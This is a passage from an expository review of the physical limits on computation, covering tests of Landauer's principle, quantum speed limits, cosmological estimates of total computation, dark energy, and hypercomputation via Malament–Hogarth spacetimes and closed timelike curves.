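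The extra heat arises because the pulse leaves the qubit and the vibration correlated, and because it disturbs the vibration enough to take it out of thermal equilibrium. Adding a term for each effect turns Landauer's inequality into an equation, which matched the data. Yan and colleagues estimated the correlation term and did not measure it directly.

*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Physics* in 2025) reports a test of a similar equation on two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. The researchers raised a barrier between the clouds and tracked the changes for up to 65 milliseconds. For each moment they measured, they repeated the experiment, released the atoms and photographed the interference pattern. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings.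 The changes in energy and entropy agreed with quantum theory. This supports the general relation between entropy and energy, but it does not test the figure kT ln 2, because the experiment did not erase a bit and the system's entropy rose instead of falling.

### Quantum speed limits

The Margolus–Levitin bound depends on a system's average energy, while the older Mandelstam–Tamm bound depends on the spread of its energies. Every isolated system must obey both, so the smaller of the two quantities sets the stricter limit.

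*Observing crossover between quantum speed limits* (Ness, 2021) reports a test of both bounds on a single atom in a trap made of laser light. The experimenters set the atom moving and used interference between matter waves to track how its quantum state changed. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound was stricter throughout in some cases, but in others the Margolus–Levitin bound became stricter later.

Another experiment, *Demonstration of quantum brachistochrones between distant states of an atom* (2020), moved an atom between well-separated places as fast as quantum mechanics allows while keeping its state intact. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound is a poor guide to the minimum time for such a move, because the atom becomes distinguishable from its starting state after covering only a small part of the distance.

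Both bounds are theorems of quantum mechanics, so a violation would have been evidence against the theory. The experiments do not show that each step of a computation needs a new distinguishable state, which is the assumption Jordan's machine avoids.

### Present computers and reversible logic

Gurses gives energies for several kinds of machine, which the table compares with the Landauer limit at 300 K.

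| Process | Energy in joules | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosome building a protein, per bit specified | 9.3 × 10^-20 | 32 |
| Smallest transistor in a 14-nanometre process, per switch | 3.2 × 10^-17 | 11,000 |
| Practical circuit with its wiring, per switch | 3 × 10^-15 | 1 million |
| El Capitan supercomputer, per bit of result | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 90 million |

El Capitan led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers through 2025. Its figure is higher partly because each bit of a result requires many switching events, and partly because the figure covers the whole machine, including memory and communication.

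Reliability explains only part of the gap. A switch needs an energy barrier to stop heat from flipping it, and Gurses estimates that a barrier of 71 kT, about 100 times the Landauer limit, would protect it for the age of the universe. Ordinary chips use far more energy than this, and they waste the energy stored in a wire's charge each time the wire switches.

Reversible logic is designed to recover that energy by moving charge slowly. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which charge passed through a resistor, no known information was erased, and the loss was much less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a measurement in which a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT dissipated 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer limit. These results show that the limit does not apply to individual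 reversible operations. A complete reversible processor would also need low losses in the clock and power supply that drive its gates.

Quantum computers that correct errors have to reset qubits repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning Control of Information Erasure in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) calculates that resetting a random bit in one error-correction scheme releases 3.87 kT of heat, which is 3.18 kT more than the minimum.

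Even if engineers built computers that reached the Landauer limit, the same energy would allow only about 10^8 times as many irreversible operations as it does on El Capitan. That would transform computing, but it would make no practical difference to a task that needs 10^301 such operations.

### Would 400 entangled particles exceed the universe's information?

Quantum computers might test a different kind of limit. A general state of two qubits requires four numbers, called amplitudes, one for each of the results 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so 400 entangled qubits, or two-state particles, require 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, which is roughly the cosmic budget.

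The physicist Paul Davies argued that if the laws of nature cannot use more information than the universe contains, they could not fully describe an arbitrary state of much more than 400 entangled particles. Quantum mechanics would then stop being accurate at about that size, and large quantum computers would fail however well engineers built them.

One objection is that amplitudes may not be information that nature has to store. A complete list of probabilities for 400 coins, allowing for every possible correlation among them, also has 2^400 entries, yet nobody concludes that 400 coins exceed the universe's information capacity. Davies's defenders could reply that coins have definite faces whether or not anyone knows them, whereas amplitudes can cancel one another and so affect what happens. Amplitudes are therefore harder to treat as descriptions of ignorance.

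Still, 400 qubits have only 2^400 perfectly distinguishable states, so they hold 400 bits by the Bekenstein bound's measure. A state that a computer prepares with a million gates can also be described briefly by listing the gates. The usual limits on information therefore do not imply Davies's cap, which is an additional hypothesis about how nature works.

In *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, Katz and Kotler (2026) propose a test of a related idea, that quantum mechanics arises from classical processes at the Planck scale. At this scale, about 10^-35 metres and 10^-43 seconds, physicists expect quantum mechanics and general relativity to conflict. They suppose that at most one classical operation can occur in each Planck volume during each Planck time. They also assume that a quantum computer with n logical qubits (error-corrected qubits, each usually built from many physical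 ones) performs the equivalent of at least 2^n classical operations.

Katz and Kotler estimate that a laboratory of 1,000 cubic metres running for a year could perform about 2^525 classical operations, so a successful computation with more than 525 logical qubits would need more operations than the laboratory could perform. If the computation could also draw on everything in its past since the Big Bang, the threshold would rise to 806 qubits. Their most generous allowance counts a separate operation for every pair of events in which one could have influenced the other. This roughly squares the number of operations, which doubles the exponent and raises the threshold to 1,609 qubits.

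The assumption about 2^n operations is the weakest part of the proposal. Nobody has proved that classical computers need that many steps to reproduce what a quantum computer does. For factoring large numbers, the task Katz and Kotler have in mind, known classical methods need far fewer. Katz and Kotler reply that a classical theory would have to reproduce the intermediate steps of the quantum algorithm as well as its answer, and that engineers test those steps separately. This makes a classical explanation less plausible but does not rule out an efficient one.

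When Katz and Kotler wrote, experiments had used at most a few dozen logical qubits. Fifty qubits have about 10^15 amplitudes, which a large data centre could store, so these experiments do not come close to testing Davies's cap. Researchers have also run larger machines without full error correction, but noise makes their results easier to simulate on classical computers, and Katz and Kotler leave open how many classical operations those results represent. Companies plan machines with thousands of logical qubits to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. If such machines worked, they would be strong evidence against Davies's cap, but physicists would have to rule out ordinary noise before attributing a failure to the cap.

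### The untested limits on information

Nobody has tested the Bekenstein bound or the holographic area bound. Even Lloyd's cooler one-kilogram computer, with a bit on each of 10^25 nuclei, would store about 10^17 times less than the Bekenstein bound allows in a litre. Existing memories store far less than that computer would, so it is hardly evidence for the bound that none of them exceeds it.

Both bounds assume that the second law holds for black holes. Gurses cites a proof by Wall, but it covers only non-interacting quantum fields. Observing Hawking radiation would support the theory of black-hole entropy that the bounds rely on. However, a black hole with the mass of the Sun should have a temperature of only about 6 × 10^-8 K. The cosmic microwave background is at 2.7 K, so the black hole would absorb far more radiation than it emitted, and astronomers have no practical way to detect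 its faint radiation.

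## How much computation the universe allows

Physicists have estimated how much computation the universe allows by applying the limits on a single computer to the universe's energy, age and size. Their results range from 10^90 to about 5 × 10^122, depending on whether the physicists count stored bits or operations, cover the past or the future, and include reversible operations.

### The past: Lloyd's estimate

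Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the Margolus–Levitin bound to all the matter whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang. If the universe has age t and its matter has density ρ, this region has a volume of about c³t³ and an energy of about ρc^5t³. The bound allows roughly one operation per second for each ħ of energy, so over the whole age of the universe

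operations ≈ ρc^5t^4/ħ.

With a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, this comes to about 10^120. Lloyd ignored factors such as 2 and π. He also derived a simpler formula, (t/t_P)², where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time of 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. For the same age, it gives about 3 × 10^121. The exponent is therefore uncertain by one or two.

This total includes reversible operations. It is very generous because it treats every particle as part of a perfectly controlled computer and ignores waste heat and the time signals take to cross the machine. The early universe adds little. Lloyd's high estimate for inflation, a proposed burst of extremely fast expansion at the beginning, is only about 10^32 operations. Gravitational energy might double the total.

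To estimate storage, Lloyd imagined converting all the matter in the universe into radiation, as he did with the ultimate laptop. That gives about 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the holographic area bound raises the figure to 10^120 bits. Nobody knows how to write data into gravity and read it back, so the lower figure is the better guide to what a memory made of matter and radiation could hold. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, use the higher figure.

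Lloyd and Reilly also estimate that all the world's computers perform between 10^20 and 10^22 operations per second. At the upper rate, the computers would need 10^98 seconds to reach 10^120 operations, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

### The future: energy that can still be collected

More time would allow more operations, but the universe's accelerating expansion is carrying matter out of reach. The usual explanation for the acceleration is dark energy, which fills empty space. In its simplest version, the cosmological constant Λ, its density never changes. Distances between galaxies then eventually grow exponentially, and each observer has a cosmological horizon beyond which no signal will ever reach them. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put this horizon about 18 billion light years away. They calculated that in about 150 billion years,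 the expansion will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies more than 5,000-fold.

In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy a civilization could still collect. They imagined self-copying machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, convert the matter they find into radiation, and beam it home. A machine can reach matter and send its energy back only if that matter is now less than half the horizon distance away. This region has an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion of the universe also stretches the returning light, so on average only an eighth of the energy sent arrives. The civilization therefore receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter now inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

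Krauss and Starkman converted this energy into a number of bits using the temperature of the cosmological horizon, which should give off faint thermal radiation, much as a black hole does. For the expansion rate they used, that temperature is about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, and keeping a computer colder would take constant work. The Landauer limit at this temperature is about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules per bit, so the energy is enough to process 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

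Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the energy where it is, and found that this would allow only about a sixth as many bits to be processed. Computers spread through space would use the local matter and send back only their answers, and each would have a limited time before it lost contact with home.

The total for the future is very close to Lloyd's total for the past. Lloyd's formula depends on the square of the universe's age, and Krauss and Starkman's depends on the inverse square of its expansion rate. The age is currently roughly one divided by the expansion rate, so the formulas give similar numbers. Lloyd's total will keep growing as the universe gets older.

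### The entropy of the horizon

The cosmological horizon also has an entropy proportional to its area, with the same 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre as a black hole. The horizon has a radius of 18 billion light years and an area of about 3.6 × 10^53 square metres, so its entropy is about 5 × 10^122 bits.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 20*, Aaronson explains why this limits computation even if space is infinite. A computation starts at a point where someone enters the input and ends at a point where someone reads the output. A bit is useful only if a signal from the starting point can reach it and a signal from it can reach the end point. The physicist Raphael Bousso argued that if Λ is constant, any region made up of such useful bits can contain at most 3π/Λ of entropy, in units where the basic physical constants equal 1. The figure of about 10^122 bits comes from this bound.

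Gurses derives a limit on irreversible operations from the horizon's entropy. A civilization inside one horizon can get rid of no more entropy than the horizon can hold, about 3 × 10^122 k. Erasing a bit produces at least k ln 2 of entropy, so the civilization can perform at most about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations in total. The limit is the same whether the entropy leaves as heat or goes into a stock of low-entropy matter.

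This is a few hundred times larger than Krauss and Starkman's total because Gurses does not consider how much energy the civilization could collect. With the same expansion rate for both, Krauss and Starkman's formula gives exactly the horizon entropy times matter's share of the universe's energy (about 0.3), divided by 64. Most of the energy inside the horizon is dark energy, which no known machine could use, and most of the matter is too far away to collect.

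| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Reversible steps included? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd: 10^120 operations | Changes to a distinguishable state | Big Bang to now | Yes | All matter computes at the Margolus–Levitin rate |
| Lloyd: 10^90 bits | Storage in matter and radiation | Now | Not applicable | All matter becomes radiation |
| Lloyd: 10^120 bits | Storage including gravity | Now | Not applicable | The area bound holds for the observable universe |
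| Krauss and Starkman: 1.35 × 10^120 bits | Bits processed at kT ln 2 each | All the future | No | Constant dark energy; machines collect matter at nearly light speed |
| Horizon entropy: about 10^122 bits | Bits usable in one computation | Any | Not applicable | Constant dark energy; Bousso's bound |
| Gurses: 5 × 10^122 operations | Irreversible operations | All the future | No | Constant dark energy; the second law holds for horizons |

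A limit of roughly 10^120 on computation in the universe is good enough for most purposes, but anyone who claims that something exceeds it should state whether it needs too many bits or too many operations.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

Before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, Dyson (1979) argued in *Time without end* that life could continue for ever on a finite store of energy. He considered an "open" universe, which expands for ever and cools towards absolute zero. He proposed that life could think more slowly as its surroundings cooled, and use less energy on each thought.

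Dyson assumed that a creature rebuilt to live at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. He measured a thought by the entropy it produces. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which produces roughly 10^23 bits of entropy for each one-second "moment of consciousness". If the number of bits per moment stays fixed, the energy per moment is proportional to the temperature T. The number of moments per second is also proportional to T, so the power is proportional to T² and falls faster than the rate of thought as the creature cools.

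A creature made of a given amount of matter can radiate heat at a maximum rate proportional to T³, where T is its temperature. Below a certain temperature, it would therefore produce waste heat faster than it could get rid of it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking only part of the time but radiating heat all the time. The fraction of time it spent active would shrink in proportion to T.

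In Dyson's worked example, T falls as t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The average rate of thought is proportional to T multiplied by the active fraction, so it falls as t^(-3/4), and the total amount of thought grows without limit as t^(1/4). The average power falls as t^(-9/8), fast enough for the total energy to stay finite. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could live for ever on about 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in a few hours.

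This plan fails if dark energy is constant, because the surroundings stop cooling at the temperature of the horizon. Each moment of thought then needs at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments. In their 2000 paper, Krauss and Starkman add that a hibernating creature needs an alarm clock. A clock in warm surroundings uses power, and any clock will eventually fail.

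### Is it worth waiting for a colder universe?

The universe won't cool for ever, but it will get much colder than it is now. Krauss and Starkman's total assumes that the civilization uses its energy at the final temperature. At today's background temperature of 2.7 K, the same 3.5 × 10^67 joules would allow only about 10^90 erasures.

The background radiation will cool to the temperature of the cosmological horizon in about 1.4 × 10^12 years. A joule will then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilizations might therefore be dormant now, which would explain why we see no sign of them.

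Even then, the civilization would have to compute slowly, because its own waste heat would warm it. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization the size of a supercluster, running at 10^-8 K, could perform about 10^93 erasures over 10^44 to 10^45 years. Close to the final temperature it could perform about 10^115, but it would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from each one. For a civilization that must finish within 10^33 years, before protons might decay, they give a total of 10^80 erasures, but the power, time and temperature they state imply about 10^90.

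Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the civilization has no reason to wait. It can put the entropy of erased bits into matter as well as into the background radiation, and today's universe is full of matter that could hold more entropy than it does. For example, heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that powers a device for erasing bits, and the device can put their entropy into the cold object. This can go on until the two objects reach the same temperature, and no energy has to leave the civilization's control.

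If a civilization radiates the heat from erasing one bit into today's sky, it loses energy that could have powered 10^30 erasures later. If it instead stores the entropy in matter it controls, it loses room for only one later erasure. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to maximum entropy. Bennett and colleagues agree that, from then on, the number of further erasures is inversely proportional to the background temperature.

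The reply therefore does not reduce the large totals for the far future. It shows that a civilization could begin its long calculations now and still reach them, provided it stored its waste entropy. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model, like the argument they criticize, leaves out complications such as the thinning of the background radiation, which would make it harder to get rid of heat.

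### Endless time with a finite memory

The totals for the future count only irreversible operations, so they don't limit the number of reversible ones. A reversible computer would still need memory, though, and with a finite memory it could do only a finite number of different computations.

A machine with three bits in all, including the bits that record which instruction comes next, has eight possible states. If it runs for eight steps without halting, its sequence of states, including the starting one, has nine entries, so at least one state has occurred twice. Because the machine follows fixed rules, it will then repeat the steps between those two occurrences forever. Similarly, a machine with m bits must halt or begin to repeat itself within 2^m steps, and running it longer produces nothing new.

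With 10^122 bits, the limit is 2^(10^122) steps, vastly more than the 10^120 operations in the cosmic budget. An error-free reversible computer with unlimited time could therefore far exceed that budget. For example, it could test every possible derivation of up to 10^120 bits, one after another, reusing the same memory. But it could never store a derivation of 10^123 bits.

Errors drastically lower the number of steps, because correcting them uses fresh bits. At one error in 10^10 steps, Gurses's limit of 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations would allow roughly 10^131 steps. A lower error rate would allow more steps, but still a finite number.

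In *A Computational Anthropic Principle*, Sivanandam (2010) reaches a similar conclusion for computers that erase bits. With unlimited time, their speed doesn't matter. They can use each available bit about twice before they reach the limit on entropy, so their total capacity is proportional to the number of bits, which is proportional to 1/Λ.

Dyson recognized that a society with a fixed number of atoms would run out of digital memory. He proposed an analogue memory instead, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars moved apart, the number of digits the angle could record would grow, but only as the logarithm of time. With constant dark energy this would not work for long, because distant stars disappear beyond the horizon. The horizon's entropy also limits the number of distinguishable states of everything inside it, and therefore the number of digits an analogue memory can record.

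Even the permitted memory would be hard to use, because expansion pulls its parts away from each other. Aaronson illustrates this with a Turing machine on a stretching tape. At each step, a new square appears between each pair of neighbouring squares with probability Λ. Squares more than about 1/Λ away recede faster than the head can move, so it can never reach them. To use the others, the head has to keep going back and forth to pull the data together. Aaronson estimates that the machine can gather roughly 1/√Λ bits in about 1/Λ steps, and he conjectures that it can't do much better.

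### If dark energy weakens

The totals for the future and the figure of 10^122 bits depend on dark energy staying constant. Recent measurements give some reason to doubt that it does.

The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Astronomers measure how large this distance appears at different times in the past to reconstruct the history of the expansion. *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (2026) describes DESI's second data release, which covers three years of observations and about 14 million objects. Papers from November 2026, including *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), still use this release.

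Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The density stays constant if w is −1 and falls as space expands if w is greater than −1. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) summarizes the original results from combining DESI data with the cosmic microwave background and one of three supernova catalogues. The fits favoured a w that is now greater than −1 and rising, and disfavoured a constant density at 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. A 3σ deviation would occur by chance about once in 370 times, and physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

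The strongest of these results, which used supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, fell to 3.2σ after the survey's team recalibrated its data. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas for how dark energy might change and found between 2.1 and 3.7σ. Other researchers doubt that dark energy is changing at all. *Sensitivity of calibration-free DESI DR2 BAO–supernova constraints to a distance-duality tilt* (2026) cites several papers that question the result, including one whose title describes the evidence as "absent" and suggests that the galaxy and supernova data are inconsistent.

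Even if dark energy is weakening, we cannot predict from the fits how far it will fall. The standard formula is w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. It is useful for describing the past, when a was between 0 and 1. But the data favour a negative wₐ, and w in the formula then grows without limit as the universe expands, which is not a believable forecast.

Lloyd's estimates would hardly change, because they concern the universe up to now. The effect on the other estimates depends on how dark energy behaves in the future.

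If dark energy settled at a lower constant density, the horizon would be larger and colder. The horizon's entropy is inversely proportional to Λ, so halving the density would double both the 10^122 bits and Gurses's total. Krauss and Starkman's total would also rise.

If dark energy kept thinning out but w stayed below −1/3, the expansion would continue to accelerate. A horizon would remain, and Krauss and Starkman point out that a civilization would still have access to only a finite part of the universe. But the horizon would keep growing and cooling. With w fixed at −2/3, for example, its distance would eventually grow in proportion to time and its entropy in proportion to time squared. The horizon would set no permanent limit on entropy and no minimum temperature. The objection about temperature would no longer apply to Dyson's plan, but the plan would still need a reliable alarm clock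 and enough memory.

If w rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the acceleration would stop and the horizon would disappear. Sivanandam notes that without a cosmological constant, an observer in the far future could access unlimited entropy, but Krauss and Starkman argue that the energy a civilization could collect would still be finite. Matter thins out as space expands, and any collecting machine's gravity can pull it in from only a limited region. In the one kind of universe where larger and larger structures keep forming, the collected matter may end up inside a black hole. Krauss and Starkman acknowledge that exotic effects of strong gravity might get around these limits.

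If w stayed below −1, the limits would be lower, because the expansion would accelerate ever more strongly and the horizon would get hotter. Krauss and Starkman found that it would then be better to compute early, close to the matter, than to send the energy home. Wang and colleagues' fits favour w below −1 in the past but above −1 today, so the present evidence points away from w staying below −1.

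A modest weakening of dark energy would not make it practical to store all the binary digits of a number like N = 2^(2^1000). N has about 10^301 of them, and for the horizon's entropy to match that number, the density of dark energy would have to settle at about 10^-179 of its present value. Even with a larger horizon, a civilization might not have enough usable matter and energy to store the digits.

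## Whether other physics would make more mathematics provable

Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. His proof leaves open whether some other physical device could, which depends on the laws of physics. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch concludes that physics determines which mathematical statements can be proved. Under different laws, physical objects could compute different functions, and people could use them to prove different statements. Deutsch adds that the same statements would still be true.

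Deutsch compares the usual view of proof with Immanuel Kant's view of geometry. Kant was certain he knew the geometry of space without observing it, and general relativity later contradicted him. Deutsch thinks mathematicians make the same mistake when they treat the rules of inference as independent of physics.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Hypercomputation* that showing a problem is unsolvable takes two steps. Mathematicians first work out how powerful a machine would have to be to solve it, and then someone has to find out whether physics allows such a machine. Turing and Gödel completed only the first step. Ord therefore writes that "what we can mathematically prove depends on physics". But Turing's argument also applies to more powerful machines, so they could not decide which machines of their own kind halt.

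### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The original Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute by following fixed rules. The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine. If the physical thesis is true, Deutsch and Ord's more powerful machines are impossible in our universe.

Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, distinguish three versions of the physical Church-Turing thesis. The modest version covers only devices that compute. The bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as we like. The super-bold version also covers questions about a system's entire future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

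Robin Gandy, Turing's student, proved a theorem in 1980 that supports the modest thesis. He showed that a machine made of discrete parts can compute only what a Turing machine can, even if it changes any number of parts at once, provided that the parts have a minimum size, signals have a maximum speed, and each state determines the next.

A 2015 result challenges the super-bold thesis more directly. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf studied infinite flat lattices of atoms. A lattice is "gapped" if its second-lowest energy is a definite amount above its lowest. They proved that no algorithm can always determine correctly, from a description of the forces between the atoms, whether a lattice is gapped, because the answer can depend on whether a given Turing machine halts. Measuring real samples would not solve the halting problem, though, because a finite lattice can look gapless until it reaches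 some enormous size, and no algorithm can calculate that size in general. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf also describe their lattices as highly artificial.

Copeland and colleagues know of no empirical evidence against the bold thesis, but they regard both it and the modest thesis as open questions.

### Landauer on the laws of physics

Physicists state their laws using real numbers, most of which have endless decimal expansions with no pattern. Landauer (1991), in *Information is Physical*, objected that nobody could calculate to unlimited precision in a universe with limited memory. He proposed that the laws of physics should ultimately require only operations that are possible in the actual universe.

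Landauer agreed that mathematicians can reason about real numbers without working out their digits. For example, a short proof shows that cos²θ + sin²θ is exactly 1. But he argued that physicists also have to calculate actual numbers. If no possible calculation can distinguish π from another number extremely close to it, then equations containing π cannot give predictions of unlimited precision. He suspected that the limit would resemble a universal source of noise more than a fixed number of digits.

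Davies, who proposed the cap of about 400 entangled particles, contrasts this view with the "Platonism" of orthodox physics, which treats the laws as infinitely precise. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* applies Landauer's view to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that predicts the future by calculating the motion of every particle. A demon limited to the universe's resources could not predict some complex systems, even in principle. Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, goes further and defines physics as what can be computed in the age of the universe. This seems a poor definition, because the boundary of physics would move as the universe aged.

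*Indeterminism, causality and information* (2020) uses Landauer's ideas to argue that real numbers cannot be physically meaningful, because almost all of them contain infinite information. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) replies that such arguments cannot settle whether real numbers accurately describe physical quantities. It accepts only that real numbers do not represent what anyone could measure or store.

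The reply seems right. Deutsch separates what is true from what anyone can prove, and we can likewise separate whether a law is true from whether anyone can calculate with it. Landauer's proposal is still a good reason to be cautious about the thought experiments below, which assume that matter follows exact solutions of physical equations without limit.

### A computer that runs for ever

In general relativity, two clocks that take different routes between the same two events can record different amounts of time. In some solutions of the theory, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, the difference can be infinite. A computer can follow a path on which its own clock runs forever, while an observer on another path takes only a finite time to get to a point where signals from every part of the computer's path can arrive.

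To find out whether a program halts, the observer writes down 0, meaning "never halts", and sends the program to the computer. The computer runs it and signals only if the program halts. If a signal arrives, the observer changes the 0 to 1. Any signal must arrive within, say, an hour, so after that the digit is the correct answer.

The observer could use the same method to find out whether ZFC is consistent. The program would list every derivation from the axioms and halt if it found a contradiction. If no signal arrived, the observer would know that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. Deutsch and Ord have this sort of case in mind.

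Gandy's theorem doesn't rule the arrangement out, although both machines are made of discrete parts and no signal travels faster than light. According to Copeland and colleagues, this is because the arrangement doesn't satisfy Gandy's assumption that each state follows from the one before. The observer ends with a 0 only if the computer never sends a signal. The computer has no last step, so no single earlier state produces that 0.

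They also ask whether this would count as computing. It would under several philosophical accounts of physical computation, but not if computing means carrying out a classical algorithm, because such an algorithm has no step that comes after infinitely many others.

Malament–Hogarth spacetimes include some well-known solutions of Einstein's equations, such as those for rotating black holes. István Németi and his collaborators have argued that a computer using such a spacetime is consistent with accepted physics and that people might build one. Others, including John Earman and John Norton, think the physical problems are serious.

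One problem is that a program that never halts may need more and more memory, and the Bekenstein bound limits how much a computer can hold. A computer with finite memory must eventually halt or repeat itself, so running it for ever would show nothing that a long enough finite run would not.

### Borsten and Kim's limit on speeding up a computer

Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects also prevent the infinite gain in time. They define the time advantage, α, as the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer. Their main result is that α can grow at most exponentially with the observer's time, at a rate set by the energies that the observer and computer can survive.

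The derivation is simplest in flat spacetime, where gravity plays no part. The computer coasts away at a steady speed, and the observer accelerates after it until they meet. As in the twin paradox, less time passes for the traveller who accelerates. If the observer has constant acceleration a for a time τ on its own clock, then in units where the speed of light is 1, the time that passes for the computer is

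(2/a) sinh(aτ/2).

Dividing by τ gives α = sinh(x)/x, where x = aτ/2. This is never more than e^x, so ln α ≤ aτ/2.

Nothing so far limits the acceleration. But quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer will detect warm radiation in what a coasting observer finds to be empty space. This is the Unruh effect, and the radiation's temperature is a/2π in units where ħ and k are also 1. An observer that can survive temperatures only up to T must therefore keep a below 2πT, which gives

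ln α ≤ πTτ.

In ordinary units the right-hand side is πkTτ/ħ. For an observer that can survive 300 K, it grows by about 1.2 × 10^14 every second. The bound rules out an infinite advantage in a finite time, but it is extremely weak as a practical limit. It would allow an advantage of 10^120 after slightly more than two trillionths of a second.

Other obstacles matter much sooner. The acceleration would be about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared, which would crush any ordinary observer. An observer who gains a factor of α must also, at some point, have an energy, as measured by the computer, of at least α times the observer's rest energy. All the matter now inside the cosmological horizon could supply a one-kilogram observer with enough energy for a factor of only about 10^52.

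In an expanding universe containing only constant dark energy, the advantage levels off at the highest temperature the observer can survive divided by the temperature of the cosmological horizon, or about 10^32 for an observer that can survive up to 300 K. Time dilation shortens the observer's wait, but it doesn't increase the amount of computation the universe allows, because the computer still has to perform every operation.

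If space closed on itself like the surface of a cylinder, an observer could circle it at nearly the speed of light and return without accelerating, so there would be no Unruh radiation. However, quantum fields in a closed space have a Casimir energy, a vacuum energy that depends on the size of the space. A fast observer would encounter this energy as a stream of momentum, which becomes destructive as the observer approaches the speed of light.

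Anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant, is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime. There the computer accelerates outwards for ever while the observer waits at a fixed position. The computer is exposed to thermal radiation at a constant temperature T. Even when T is low, this radiation occasionally contains a particle of very high energy, and a computer that runs for ever will almost certainly be hit by one energetic enough to destroy it. Its expected lifetime can be extremely long but is finite, and is roughly proportional to e^(E/T), where E is the greatest energy it can withstand.

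Rotating black holes, which have an inner horizon inside the outer one, are the hardest case. According to classical relativity, an observer who falls in can receive, by the time they reach the inner horizon, every signal that a computer outside will ever send. Real black holes evaporate, so Borsten and Kim imagine preventing this by surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature, but that radiation eventually destroys the computer. They dismiss permanent black hole remnants by appealing to conjectures about quantum gravity.

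This gives the computer a finite lifetime but does not establish Borsten and Kim's limit on the rate. An observer falling fast enough can get from the outer horizon to the inner one in an arbitrarily short time by its own clock, so a single plunge can exceed the limit. They therefore claim only that the limit holds on average over a long time. Exceeding that average would require the observer to survive repeated plunges, which they rule out with the "no-transmission principle", a proposal by Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz which implies that the inner horizon destroys anything that tries to cross it. Mathematical work on the instability of inner horizons supports this, but the principle remains a conjecture.

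Solving the halting problem this way requires the computer to run for an unlimited time, so a finite lifetime is a more serious obstacle here than a limited speed. If the computer will eventually fail, an observer who receives no signal learns only that the program did not halt before the failure. An observer who learns this inside a black hole cannot tell anyone outside.

Borsten and Kim assume that the observer has a body and exclude an observer made purely of information. A machine could scan such an observer's mind and send it as a beam of light to a distant mirror and back. No time passes along a ray of light, so the observer would experience no delay while the computer worked. The time advantage would be infinite only because the observer's time was zero, and the computer would still have only as long as the light took to return, which is finite in flat spacetime. Storing the observer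 in a file and restarting it later would have much the same effect. Either method would spare the observer a long wait without solving the halting problem.

### Computing with loops in time

General relativity also has solutions with closed timelike curves, which are paths that lead back into their own past. In *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) doubt that a computer on such a path could make a computation lasting 10^1000 years feasible just by sending the answer back to before it started. They therefore allow only short computations inside the loop, so any extra power has to come from the requirement that events in the loop be consistent.

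Suppose a loop carries one bit back in time and a gate flips it on the way. The bit would then have to equal its own opposite, which is impossible. In 1991 Deutsch proposed that such paradoxes don't occur because the loop has to preserve only the probabilities of the bit's values. Here the bit would be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and flipping it would leave those probabilities unchanged.

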